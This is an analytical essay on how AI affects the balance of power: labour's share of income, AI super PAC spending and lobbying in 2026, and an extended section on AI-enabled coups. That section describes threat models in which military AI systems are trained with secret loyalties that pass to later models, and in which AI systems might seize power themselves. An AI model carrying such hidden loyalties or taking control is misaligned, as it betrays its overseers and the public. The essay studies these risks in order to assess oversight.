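AI could lower the labour share without replacing anyone. Suppose a chip designer adds $250 billion a year to a business sector of $25 trillion and pays almost none of it as wages. The labour share falls from 52.8% to 52.3%, although every worker elsewhere has the same job, pay and bargaining position as before. The chip company's owners have gained money and perhaps political influence, but an indicator of workers' leverage should not have fallen, as the labour share did.

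The AI boom can also raise labour's share, because Roytburg reports that data centres are keeping construction and manufacturing busy, which creates wages. Many of the servers are imported, and buying an imported server adds nothing to GDP, because the purchase counts as investment but is subtracted as an import. The server affects the labour share only once it starts to earn money.

### Direct evidence on AI and pay

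The most worrying evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a Stanford study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen that used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. There was no such decline among older workers in the same occupations. The study controlled for shocks that hit whole firms, which rules out some other explanations but not all. For example, software companies hired unusually many young people in 2021 and may have stopped doing so.

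Even if AI caused the entire decline, it would barely change the national labour share. If these young workers earned 1% of all pay, losing 13% of their pay would lower a labour share of 52.8% by 0.07 percentage points, which is less than a typical revision. So a flat labour share would not prove that AI has no effect on workers' prospects, and the recent fall of several points can't be mainly due to these young workers.

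Researchers at Brookings and the Yale Budget Lab were more sceptical in October 2025. They found that the mix of occupations had not changed much faster since ChatGPT's release than during earlier waves of technology, such as the spread of the internet. Their method would detect a large, general disruption but could easily miss one that mainly affected young people in a few occupations, so the two results are compatible.

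In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours by 2024, and could rule out average effects of more than about 2%. This is stronger evidence on pay than the American studies, because it compares people and workplaces that adopted the tools with ones that didn't. But it covers simple chatbots, not agents that complete a day's work on their own.

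All three studies give good reason to doubt that AI caused much of the fall in labour's share up to 2025, but they are weak evidence about late 2026 because they are old compared with the technology. The best test would be to repeat the Danish comparison every year and include each workplace's profits, which would show whether the gains go to workers or owners.

### Problems with the numerator and denominator

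Some of the long fall may come from the way statisticians calculate the share. They must divide the income of the self-employed into pay for their work and a return on their capital. The BLS assumes that the self-employed earn as much per hour for their work as employees do. If a lawyer with her own practice makes $300,000 and an employee working the same hours would make $80,000, the remaining $220,000 counts as income from capital, although she may own very little capital. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin estimated in 2013 that this method accounted for about a third of the published decline.

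Depreciation is a larger problem for AI, because chips lose value quickly. Suppose a business produces 100, pays 55 in wages and sets aside 15 to replace worn-out equipment, which leaves 30 for its owners. It then buys AI chips, and output and depreciation each rise by 6, to 106 and 21. The labour share falls from 55% to 51.9%, even though workers still get 55 and owners still get 30. Subtracting depreciation from output first gives a *net* labour share of 64.7% both before and after the purchase.

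A third dispute concerns intangible capital, such as software and research. Suppose a company has sales of 100 and pays 60 in wages, of which 10 goes to engineers who develop software for its own use. If statisticians treat the software as an everyday cost, the labour share is 60%. If they treat it as an investment, they add 10 to output, and the share drops to 54.5%. The BEA reclassified first software and then research as investment. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argued in 2020 that this treatment explains the entire long-run fall in the labour share.

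The fall is still real under this result, because software earns money for whoever owns it. But the result means that spending on AI research can push the labour share down while engineers' pay is rising. Publishing the gross and net shares together, with and without intangible investment, would make it much easier to see which falls are due to accounting.

### AI's share of output

Kulveit and colleagues also want to track AI's share of GDP, but no official series measures it, and it is hard to define. Adding up the revenue of AI companies counts the same money twice when a developer pays a cloud company for chips. Counting all output produced with the help of AI would soon include nearly everything. The most defensible measure is the value added by companies that sell AI models and computing, which avoids the double counting but misses AI systems that firms build for themselves.

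Even a perfect version of this indicator would understate how much work AI has taken over, and the understatement grows as AI gets cheaper. Suppose AI takes over work for which companies used to pay $100 billion in wages, and competition between AI suppliers pushes the price down to $5 billion. AI's measured output rises by only $5 billion, although workers have lost $100 billion. The indicator is better suited to showing how much money AI suppliers have, some of which they can spend on politics.

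### Labour's share of tax revenue

The rentier argument is about government revenue, so labour's share of taxes tests it more directly than labour's share of income. This share is payroll taxes plus income tax on wages, divided by all government revenue. Individual income and payroll taxes brought in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue in 2024. Some of the income tax was on dividends and capital gains, but the government still depends on people who work much more than a typical oil state does.

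This indicator depends on tax law as well as on AI. If Congress cut payroll taxes and raised taxes on profits, labour's share of tax revenue would fall immediately, without any change in what workers can do. If profits grew and Congress didn't tax them, the indicator would stay high while the government ran short of money. Roytburg raises the second possibility, that the economy could grow much faster than its tax base.

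Many people who expect AI to replace workers want to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income from the proceeds. That would protect people from poverty, but it would also make the government's revenue more like an oil state's. Citizens could no longer defend their payments by threatening to stop working, so they would have to rely on votes, courts and other institutions. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil since 1982. Voters have made it hard to abolish, but politicians have often cut the amount.

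### Who gets the wages

The labour share counts a chief executive's salary and a cleaner's wages alike, so it would not change if AI companies paid a few thousand researchers enough to offset the losses of millions of clerks. Statistics by pay group would show this shift. The share of national income going to the lowest-paid 90% of workers could fall from 35% to 30% while the total labour share stayed at 53%. For the Stanford results, a breakdown by age and occupation would be more useful than one by pay.

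None of these figures measures what workers could achieve by refusing to work. Researchers could get closer by studying strikes and other stoppages. If a strike by half of a company's claims staff delayed 40% of claims in 2022 but only 5% in 2026, the staff have lost most of their leverage, even if their pay is the same. Strikes are rare and unions choose when to call them, so this comparison would need many cases. But it might reveal a loss of leverage before it affects wages.

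## AI companies' money in the 2026 US elections

Workers may lose influence as AI gets better at their jobs, but the owners of AI companies have gained a lot of money they can spend on politics. In the United States, much of this spending goes through super PACs (political action committees), which can raise and spend unlimited sums, including money from companies, but only on "independent expenditures", as the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2026) explains in a legal complaint. A super PAC can buy advertisements that praise or attack a candidate, but it can't give the candidate money or coordinate the advertisements with the campaign.

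*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in the 2026 congressional elections. About $50 million of it helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans. Campaign filings make this money unusually easy to count, but the totals measure a resource and don't show whether any law changed.

### Two networks that want different rules

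Most of the money came from two networks. The details in the table come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for the news outlet The Intercept.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and a single national AI standard | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent donors | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million |
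| Arm that supports Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm that supports Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

Leading the Future started in August 2025. By April 2026, it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to the nonprofit Public First Action in February (WYSU, 2026). Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the donation on elections. But Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in one quarter, though that money may have come from other donors. Even so, a restricted donation can indirectly help pay for a campaign if it covers costs that the nonprofit would otherwise have paid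 from its unrestricted funds.

The companies also disagree about legislation. In Illinois, OpenAI supported a bill under which developers of the most advanced models would not be liable for causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic supported another bill that would require developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents, according to *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026). Anthropic's position may not put the public interest first, since a large developer can afford to comply with safety rules more easily than a small competitor can. White told WYSU that the networks' rivalry mirrors the commercial competition between the two companies.

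A total for "AI money" combines spending by networks on opposite sides. If each network spent $10 million against the other's candidate, the $20 million total would make the industry look powerful, even though the two campaigns might have cancelled each other out. A better method is to sort the money by the policy it is meant to promote. But the networks could still narrow the debate together, because a politician who wants to halt AI development has no comparable donor.

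### The Bores race and South Carolina

By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, was running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First supported him. Fortune (2026) puts AI spending on the race at $27 million, apparently because it includes more groups on Bores's side.

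Bores lost to Micah Lasher, although Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by about two to one. Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, but his defeat may not get it the policy it wanted. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either company. If he votes as Bores would have, Leading the Future spent $8 million without changing a vote in Congress, though the spending may have frightened other legislators.

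Both networks spent much less in the general election. By late October, 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. The contested race they spent the most on was in South Carolina, where American Mission and a super PAC that promotes data centres spent $4.8 million over the whole campaign to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%.

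### Why a win rate misleads

Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates by the summer, of whom 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still waiting for theirs, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, a Democratic congressman. Public First Action's candidates had won 10 of 11 races. The two networks want opposite things, but both could claim a win rate above 90%.

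They could do this because they mostly backed likely winners. White looked at 171 contests in which crypto or AI super PACs spent money, and found that the outcome was never in doubt in 105 of them (61%). Those safe contests received only 18% of the money. A group that backs 90 sure winners and 10 candidates with even chances can expect to win 95% of its races, even if its money has no effect. Small donations to sure winners may still buy goodwill, which the win rate doesn't measure.

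The clearest example comes from Fairshake, the crypto super PAC on which the AI networks modelled themselves. It claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, finds that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. (Her counts add up to 84 of 92, so the two tallies differ slightly.)

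A similar calculation is possible for the AI networks. Sataua's results and *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) cover seven competitive general-election races in which at least one of the two networks had spent money, in the general election or an earlier primary. Leading the Future's candidates won in Florida's 25th District but lost in South Carolina, Montana's 1st District and North Carolina's 1st. Public First was on the winning side in Nebraska and Colorado's 8th District, and on the losing side in Alabama's 2nd and Florida's 25th.

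| Measure of success | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backed candidates who won their primaries, by summer 2026 | 25 of 26 | 10 of 11 |
| Competitive general elections | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| The same races plus the Bores primary | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Share of the money in those five races that got the intended result | 59% | 5% |

Public First does better in the second row, but Leading the Future does far better in the last row because the Bores primary accounts for most of the money. The second row includes Florida's 25th District, which White doesn't list as competitive. Without that race, the row would be 0 of 3 for Leading the Future and 2 of 3 for Public First. The count excludes several races that were still too close to call on 4 November.

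A third group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, and all four lost.

These losses don't show that AI money is useless or backfired. The two networks got what they wanted in three of eight attempts in competitive general elections. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, they would succeed three times or fewer in 36% of cases. Most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Republicans lost many close races for reasons that had little to do with AI.

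The effect of the money, by Dahl's subtraction, is a candidate's chance of winning with it minus her chance without it. Researchers could compare Republicans who received AI money with similar Republicans who didn't. If both groups did six points worse than their party had in the previous election, the money probably made little difference. This comparison isn't perfect either, because the networks choose their races using private polls that researchers can't see.

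### Influence without victory

A network can influence legislators even if its candidates lose. White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage comes from legislators' fear of it. In 2024 Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, called being anti-crypto "a good way to end your career". A legislator who believes the same about AI may quietly drop a bill, and no campaign filing will record it. Bachrach and Baratz accused Dahl of missing this kind of power in his study of New Haven. A network's unspent money may add more to this power than the money it spends. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, according to Stan.

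Researchers could look for this effect by comparing legislators who are running again with those who are retiring and so face no campaign. Suppose the share who sponsor AI safety bills falls from 30% to 20% among those running again, and from 30% to 28% among those retiring. The fall is eight percentage points larger in the first group, which would be a rough estimate of how much electoral pressure discouraged sponsorship. To separate AI money from other pressures, they could check whether the fall was larger in states where Leading the Future had been active. Confidential interviews with legislators' staff would also help, because staff know which bills their bosses considered and abandoned.

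So far the evidence that AI money has silenced politicians is weak. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the spending made AI a more visible issue for voters. According to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. According to an article posted by Encode, Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, thinks advocates of regulation are just trying to spin Bores's defeat. Both sides have an interest in their interpretation, and a nervous state legislator could reasonably draw either lesson from what happened to Bores.

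Even a victory would be weak evidence of what voters think of AI, because the advertisements often avoid the subject. In the Illinois primaries, AI and crypto groups promised to fight the Trump administration and only occasionally referred to their own industries, according to Fortune (2026).

### Counting lobbyists

AI companies also lobby sitting legislators. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying disclosures for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "data centers" and "autonomous vehicles".

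| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All federal lobbyists | 12,663 | 13,699 |
| Lobbyists who reported work on AI | 1,332 (11%) | 3,570 (26%) |
| Pairs of one lobbyist and one client | 1,672 | 6,110 |

The number of AI lobbyists rose by 2,238 while the whole profession grew by only 1,036, so much of the rise must come from lobbyists who switched to AI or added it to their other work. A lobbyist counts even if she mentioned AI only once in the year, but the search misses anyone who lobbied for data centres and described the work as "energy infrastructure". The last row is the best measure of activity because it increases when an existing lobbyist takes on another client.

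Corporations and their trade groups account for 82% of these pairs. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55). But among corporate clients, software and services companies hired only about 30% of the lobbyists. Hospitals, banks, retailers and weapons makers also lobby on AI, and their goals often differ from those of AI developers. An insurer, for example, might oppose limits on automated denials but have no opinion on safety tests for advanced models.

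In the first quarter of 2026, 11 large technology companies spent $20 million on federal lobbying, according to Munis. Meta spent $7.1 million, Alphabet $4.1 million, Anthropic $1.56 million and OpenAI $1.02 million. Anthropic's spending had more than quadrupled in a year and OpenAI's had almost doubled. The totals for Meta and Alphabet cover every subject they lobby on, including privacy and taxes, not just AI policy. Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts AI lobbying in the whole of 2025 at a record $130 million.

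### What disclosure misses

Super PACs must report whom they pay, but paying through a company set up as an intermediary can hide who ultimately receives the money. American Mission and Think Big each sent more than 90% of their spending in early 2026 to a company registered in Delaware, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The two companies registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. By late October they had received $38.7 million, if Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's figures correctly.

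In May the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), alleging that these were shell companies that concealed how the super PACs spent their money (Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026)). Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. The FEC currently has too few members to act on complaints.

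The arrangement hides which consultants, pollsters and advertisers worked for the networks. Some of them may not want their other clients to know. It doesn't hide the network's main donors or which candidates it helped, so the spending totals for each race are still usable. Other gaps are worse for a researcher who wants to know who is trying to influence whom:

- Nonprofits such as Public First Action generally don't have to name their donors.
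- Some groups form super PACs shortly before an election and time their spending so that voters don't learn who paid until afterwards, a practice described in Campaign Legal Center's *Pop-up” Super PACs Game the System to Leave Voters in the Dark*.
- The $79 million covers only seats in Congress, but AI super PACs also spent money on state elections (Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).
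- Lobbying disclosures don't cover everything that companies do to influence regulators. Tanglis and O'Grady give the example of a consulting firm run by a former chairman of the federal energy regulator, which represents data centre companies when the operator of a regional electricity grid consults on its rules.

### Testing measures of influence on the pre-emption fight

Even complete filings would not show whether companies got the laws they wanted. Political scientists use the term *regulatory capture* for cases where the people who make or enforce rules come to serve an industry instead of the public. *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a 2014 book by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a demanding standard for proving it. A researcher must say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry acted deliberately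 and effectively enough to have caused the change.

The dispute over state AI laws is a good test case because the companies' wishes are public. A federal law can override, or *pre-empt*, state laws. Supporters of pre-emption argue that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies, and might contradict each other. Opponents reply that Congress has passed no general AI law, so overriding the states would leave very few rules. Anthropic is between the two, opposing a freeze on state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". In the RAND model's terms, pre-emption would greatly reduce the number of decisive coalitions. New York's legislature and governor can now set rules for AI in New York, but after pre-emption only a coalition in Washington could do so.

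In 2025 the Republican senator Ted Cruz promoted a budget bill provision to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since an order can't repeal them. In 2026 Trump and congressional leaders again tried to pass a federal law overriding state AI laws, according to Demand Progress' *AI Money Watch Tracks Big Tech Super PAC Leading the Future’s Efforts*.

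Researchers can use software to look for passages in bills that legislators copied from companies' proposals. In 2019 *USA Today* and two partners found at least 10,000 state bills from the previous eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from interest groups' model bills. The method works best on long, distinctive passages, so it is less useful for a ban on state AI laws, which can be a single sentence. The idea of a ban also had several sources. OpenAI asked the White House for pre-emption of state AI laws in March 2025, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had already proposed a moratorium in 2024.

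A program that compares only the wording of bills can also match bills with opposing purposes. The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 both used thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The RAISE Act used them to define the disasters that developers had to guard against, while the Illinois bill used them to define the disasters for which developers would not be liable.

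**Meeting logs.** The European Union's commissioners have to publish their meetings with lobbyists, but members of Congress don't. Such logs would show who gets access, and their dates could rule out some explanations. For example, Trump hosted technology leaders for a dinner in September 2025, three months before his order, but he had already called for a single federal standard in July. The dinner therefore can't explain why he first supported one, though earlier meetings might.

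People have moved between government and industry in both directions. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former congressman Garret Graves lead the AI Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include Meta, Microsoft and Google. The venture capitalist David Sacks became the White House's adviser on AI and crypto, and Leading the Future planned from the start to align itself with his views on regulation (Fortune, 2025).

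There is good evidence that such connections are valuable. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. This shows that clients pay for access, but not that access changes laws. Sacks's appointment is also ambiguous, because a president who already wanted light regulation would choose an adviser who agreed with him.

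Voters think by two to one that states should be able to pass their own AI laws, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that opposes pre-emption. Answers to such a question depend heavily on its wording. Many of the same people might also say yes to "one clear national standard", so a fair poll would describe both options and ask people to choose.

If the two-to-one figure is roughly right, the Senate's vote in 2025 followed public opinion and the executive order went against it. That makes the order better evidence of capture than anything Congress did, although Trump's own views could explain it without any lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady say the public overwhelmingly wants AI regulation, and they also blame lobbyists for Congress's failure to pass it. But Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and found that even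 when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. Congress's inaction on AI is therefore close to what one would expect without unusual pressure from AI companies.

The comparison with public opinion comes closest to measuring an effect, but it can't identify the cause. The other measures help to trace causes without showing how much they mattered. Researchers could combine them in the new Congress by recording now what every returning member has said about pre-emption, how much help each received from the two networks, and what voters in each state or district want. If pre-emption comes to a vote, they could see whether members who received Leading the Future's money, or watched it attack a neighbour, moved further from their earlier positions and their voters' views than other members did.

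## Unreleased models and automated force

AI companies gain influence from campaign spending and lobbying only if voters and legislators go along, but some researchers worry about a route to power that would need hardly anyone's agreement. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. The plotters could be the leaders of an AI company, military officers, or a head of government who wants to stay in office.

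### Why coups have needed many people

A president who orders the arrest of the opposition needs soldiers to make the arrests, officials to keep paying the soldiers, and other units to stay in their barracks. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners formally commanded the army, the police and the KGB, but their coup collapsed in three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building.

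AI could remove the need for large-scale human cooperation. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Leaders of such large undertakings have to persuade many people that the work is at least acceptable, but they wouldn't have to if AI systems did the work.

The argument also depends on unequal access, because if everybody had equally good AI, the plotters' opponents would have it too. Companies already use some models they haven't released, and AI that automates AI research could greatly increase one developer's lead.

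Hadshar describes three ways in which plotters could gain control of a military's AI systems:

- The military could openly train the systems to obey a particular official instead of the law.
- Someone at the developer could give the systems a secret loyalty, which they might pass on to later models that they help to build.
- A country or company with much better hacking abilities could break into many systems at once.

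Taking over one government wouldn't by itself meet Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration, which also requires that nobody can reverse the result. Hadshar likewise treats a coup as one possible step towards extreme power concentration.

### Objections to the argument

Mature democracies almost never have coups, and armies have good reason to avoid weapons that someone could turn on their own government. Hadshar accepts this but argues that rival great powers could rush deployment and that even rigorous tests might miss a secret loyalty. The force needn't be large either, since a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

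AI might also spread too widely for anyone to get far ahead. Hadshar notes that automated research may not speed up progress much, more companies may reach the frontier, and competition may give ordinary customers better and better models. Most powerful people would also lose out if a rival seized control, so they have a reason to prevent it. She thinks society may well adapt, but perhaps not quickly enough. Open-weight models are still months rather than years behind, which supports the sceptics for now. But researchers measure that lag against released models, and the argument is about unreleased ones.

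A reply in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup attempt would make it easier for AI systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotter would have to trust AI systems to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use people to keep them in check. Some people who worry more about AI systems seizing power than about human coups think a human takeover might at least prevent that, but the reply argues that an attempt would mostly reduce the chance that nobody takes over. It concedes that if the systems handed power to the plotter as instructed, that would be some evidence that they do what people tell them.

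Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent institutions, so that no group has them alone. One objection is that this also gives more people a chance to misuse or leak the capabilities. Sharing with a few trusted institutions is safer than releasing a model to everyone, but whoever chooses those institutions holds a form of power.

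### How far ahead the internal models are

A developer's internal lead is the time between when its staff start using a model and when the public gets one that is as good. For example, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, a lead of about seven months. Outsiders could work this out only because OpenAI later chose to publish the training date.

The same lead in months can mean very different gaps in ability. If some measure of capability doubles every d months, a lead of g months makes the internal model better by a factor of

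2^(g/d).

If capability doubles every four months, an internal model with a four-month lead over released models is twice as capable as they are. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would make it 16 times as capable, but a regulator who tracked only the length of the lead would see no change.

People who rely on open-weight models are further behind. If the internal lead is four months and open models trail the best released models by six to ten months, these users are 10 to 14 months behind the developer's own staff.

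### Who can use them without restrictions

Far fewer people can use a model without restrictions than can use it at all. Suppose 3,000 employees can use a company's newest model, 50 can use a version that hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests, and three can turn off the logs. The company could truthfully report that thousands of people have access. But the important number for a coup is the fewest people who could together secretly run the unrestricted version on a large share of the company's chips. That number is one if any of the three people who can turn off the logs could do this alone.

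Audits could make secret use harder, depending on who chooses the auditors, whether they can examine internal models and logs, and whether they can publish what they find without the company's permission. An auditor who sees only the version customers will get can't rule out that managers have a different one.

### How many tasks need someone who could refuse

The last quantity is the share of military, police and administrative tasks that need a human who could refuse. Administrative tasks belong here because a government can also coerce people by freezing their bank accounts or cancelling their passports. A person should count as able to refuse only if she understands what she is approving and has time to object.

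Suppose an unlawful operation needs 200 people, each with an independent 2% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or 98%. The table shows how this chance changes as AI systems replace the people.

| Share of the roles automated | People still needed | Chance that at least one refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 98% |
| 50% | 100 | 87% |
| 90% | 20 | 33% |
| 99% | 2 | 4% |

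Automating the first half of the roles removes little of the protection, while automating the last few removes nearly all of it. The numbers are invented, and real refusals aren't independent, because soldiers watch what others do. One refusal also rarely stops an operation. But the general pattern is plausible, and it means the average share of tasks automated can look reassuring until quite late. AI systems that reliably refused unlawful orders could restore some of the protection, if nobody could quietly retrain them.

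### What anyone has to disclose

Very little of this information is public.

| Quantity | What is public | What laws or policies require |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of internal models | Release dates, and training dates if a developer volunteers them | California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU requires notice when a model passes a computing threshold |
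| People with unrestricted access | Apparently no regular count | Developers' security policies describe controls on access, usually without numbers |
| Outside audits | Some test results, mostly when a model comes out | Six companies have promised independent audits |
| Tasks that need a human who could refuse | Troop numbers and the Defense Department's total of AI uses | A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but no published count |

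California's law, in force since January 2026, is the most relevant because it covers models that a company uses only internally. But the state keeps the summaries it receives confidential. The law also defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, so a bloodless seizure of power by a company's managers could fall outside the definition. The EU's AI Act mostly regulates models that companies put on the European market.

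Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised the audits in an agreement they signed with the White House in September 2026. The agreement also calls for "robust internal controls", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Duball describes the arrangement as self-regulation, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The audits could provide the best evidence so far on access if they cover internal models and the companies publish the results. A company that broke the promise would risk embarrassment, but apparently no legal penalty.

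### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 a supplier's right to refuse certain uses of its models became the subject of two lawsuits. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. In July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. That autumn the department asked it to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

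According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree on 24 February. If it didn't, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it.

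| Party | What it could refuse | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To sign a contract without its two restrictions | Enforce the restrictions technically, or see directly how the department used Claude |
| Department of War | To buy Claude or let contractors use it in the department's systems | According to the California court, punish Anthropic for its criticism or ban contractors from all dealings with it |
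| Defence contractors | To work with Anthropic, or else to work for the department | Do both while the ban applied |
| People whom the department might watch or attack | Nothing | Take part in the negotiations |

Each side won in one court. On 27 August, the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, although the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld, 2–1, the department's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain under a different law, a 2018 procurement security act. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights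 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely.

For now, Anthropic has kept its restrictions and lost the customer. By Dahl's subtraction, its refusal gave it little power over what the department does if other suppliers offer equally good models without conditions. A supplier's refusal matters more when its models are further ahead. Hegseth said that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, but he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and by August the government was discussing working with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos.

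A count of formal decision rights in 2025 would have listed Anthropic as having a veto over two uses of Claude, but in practice it had only a contract clause. The version of Claude it supplied to the government recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the safeguard couldn't intervene. The court rulings also don't show how many surveillance or weapons tasks the department has automated, a figure needed to measure human refusal.

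The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in the appeals case, argues that a company embedded in military systems shouldn't keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The coup argument partly supports this, because the leaders of an AI company could abuse such a veto too. The government at first argued that Anthropic might have backdoor access to Claude once it was running in national security systems. The California court found that Anthropic has no such access. Anthropic therefore can't stop the department from breaking the contract, but it also can't sabotage the army's software or use it for its own purposes. A law against the two uses would bind all suppliers and wouldn't require trust in any company's leaders, but only if someone outside the department could check that the department obeyed it.

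### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models "in recent months", researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the findings to the US government and restricted access to them. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

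It isn't clear how many governments know the details. The joint statement mentions only the American government. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies also called for a faster move to the new standards. However, they could have done so without seeing the findings.

The episode shows that unreleased models can give a few people knowledge that nearly everyone else lacks, but outsiders can't calculate any of the quantities above from it. Without dates, they can't tell how long the companies have had this knowledge. The word "restricted" could mean ten people or 500. The discoveries don't prove that the unreleased models are far ahead, since released models might have found the same weaknesses with enough effort. The companies are also adding safeguards to their commercial models, which suggests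 they take this possibility seriously.

The government provides some outside scrutiny, but it isn't a neutral auditor. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to replace their encryption faster. The NSA also intercepts foreign communications, so it has an interest in both fixing weaknesses and using them.

The secrecy still seems justified for a time. If the companies published their methods now, attackers could use them before most organisations had replaced the affected systems. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to take until the first half of 2027 to replace their own, even after bringing forward work they had planned to do several years from now. But they warn that "American labs are not the only research labs", so secrecy may protect the public only until someone else makes the same discoveries.

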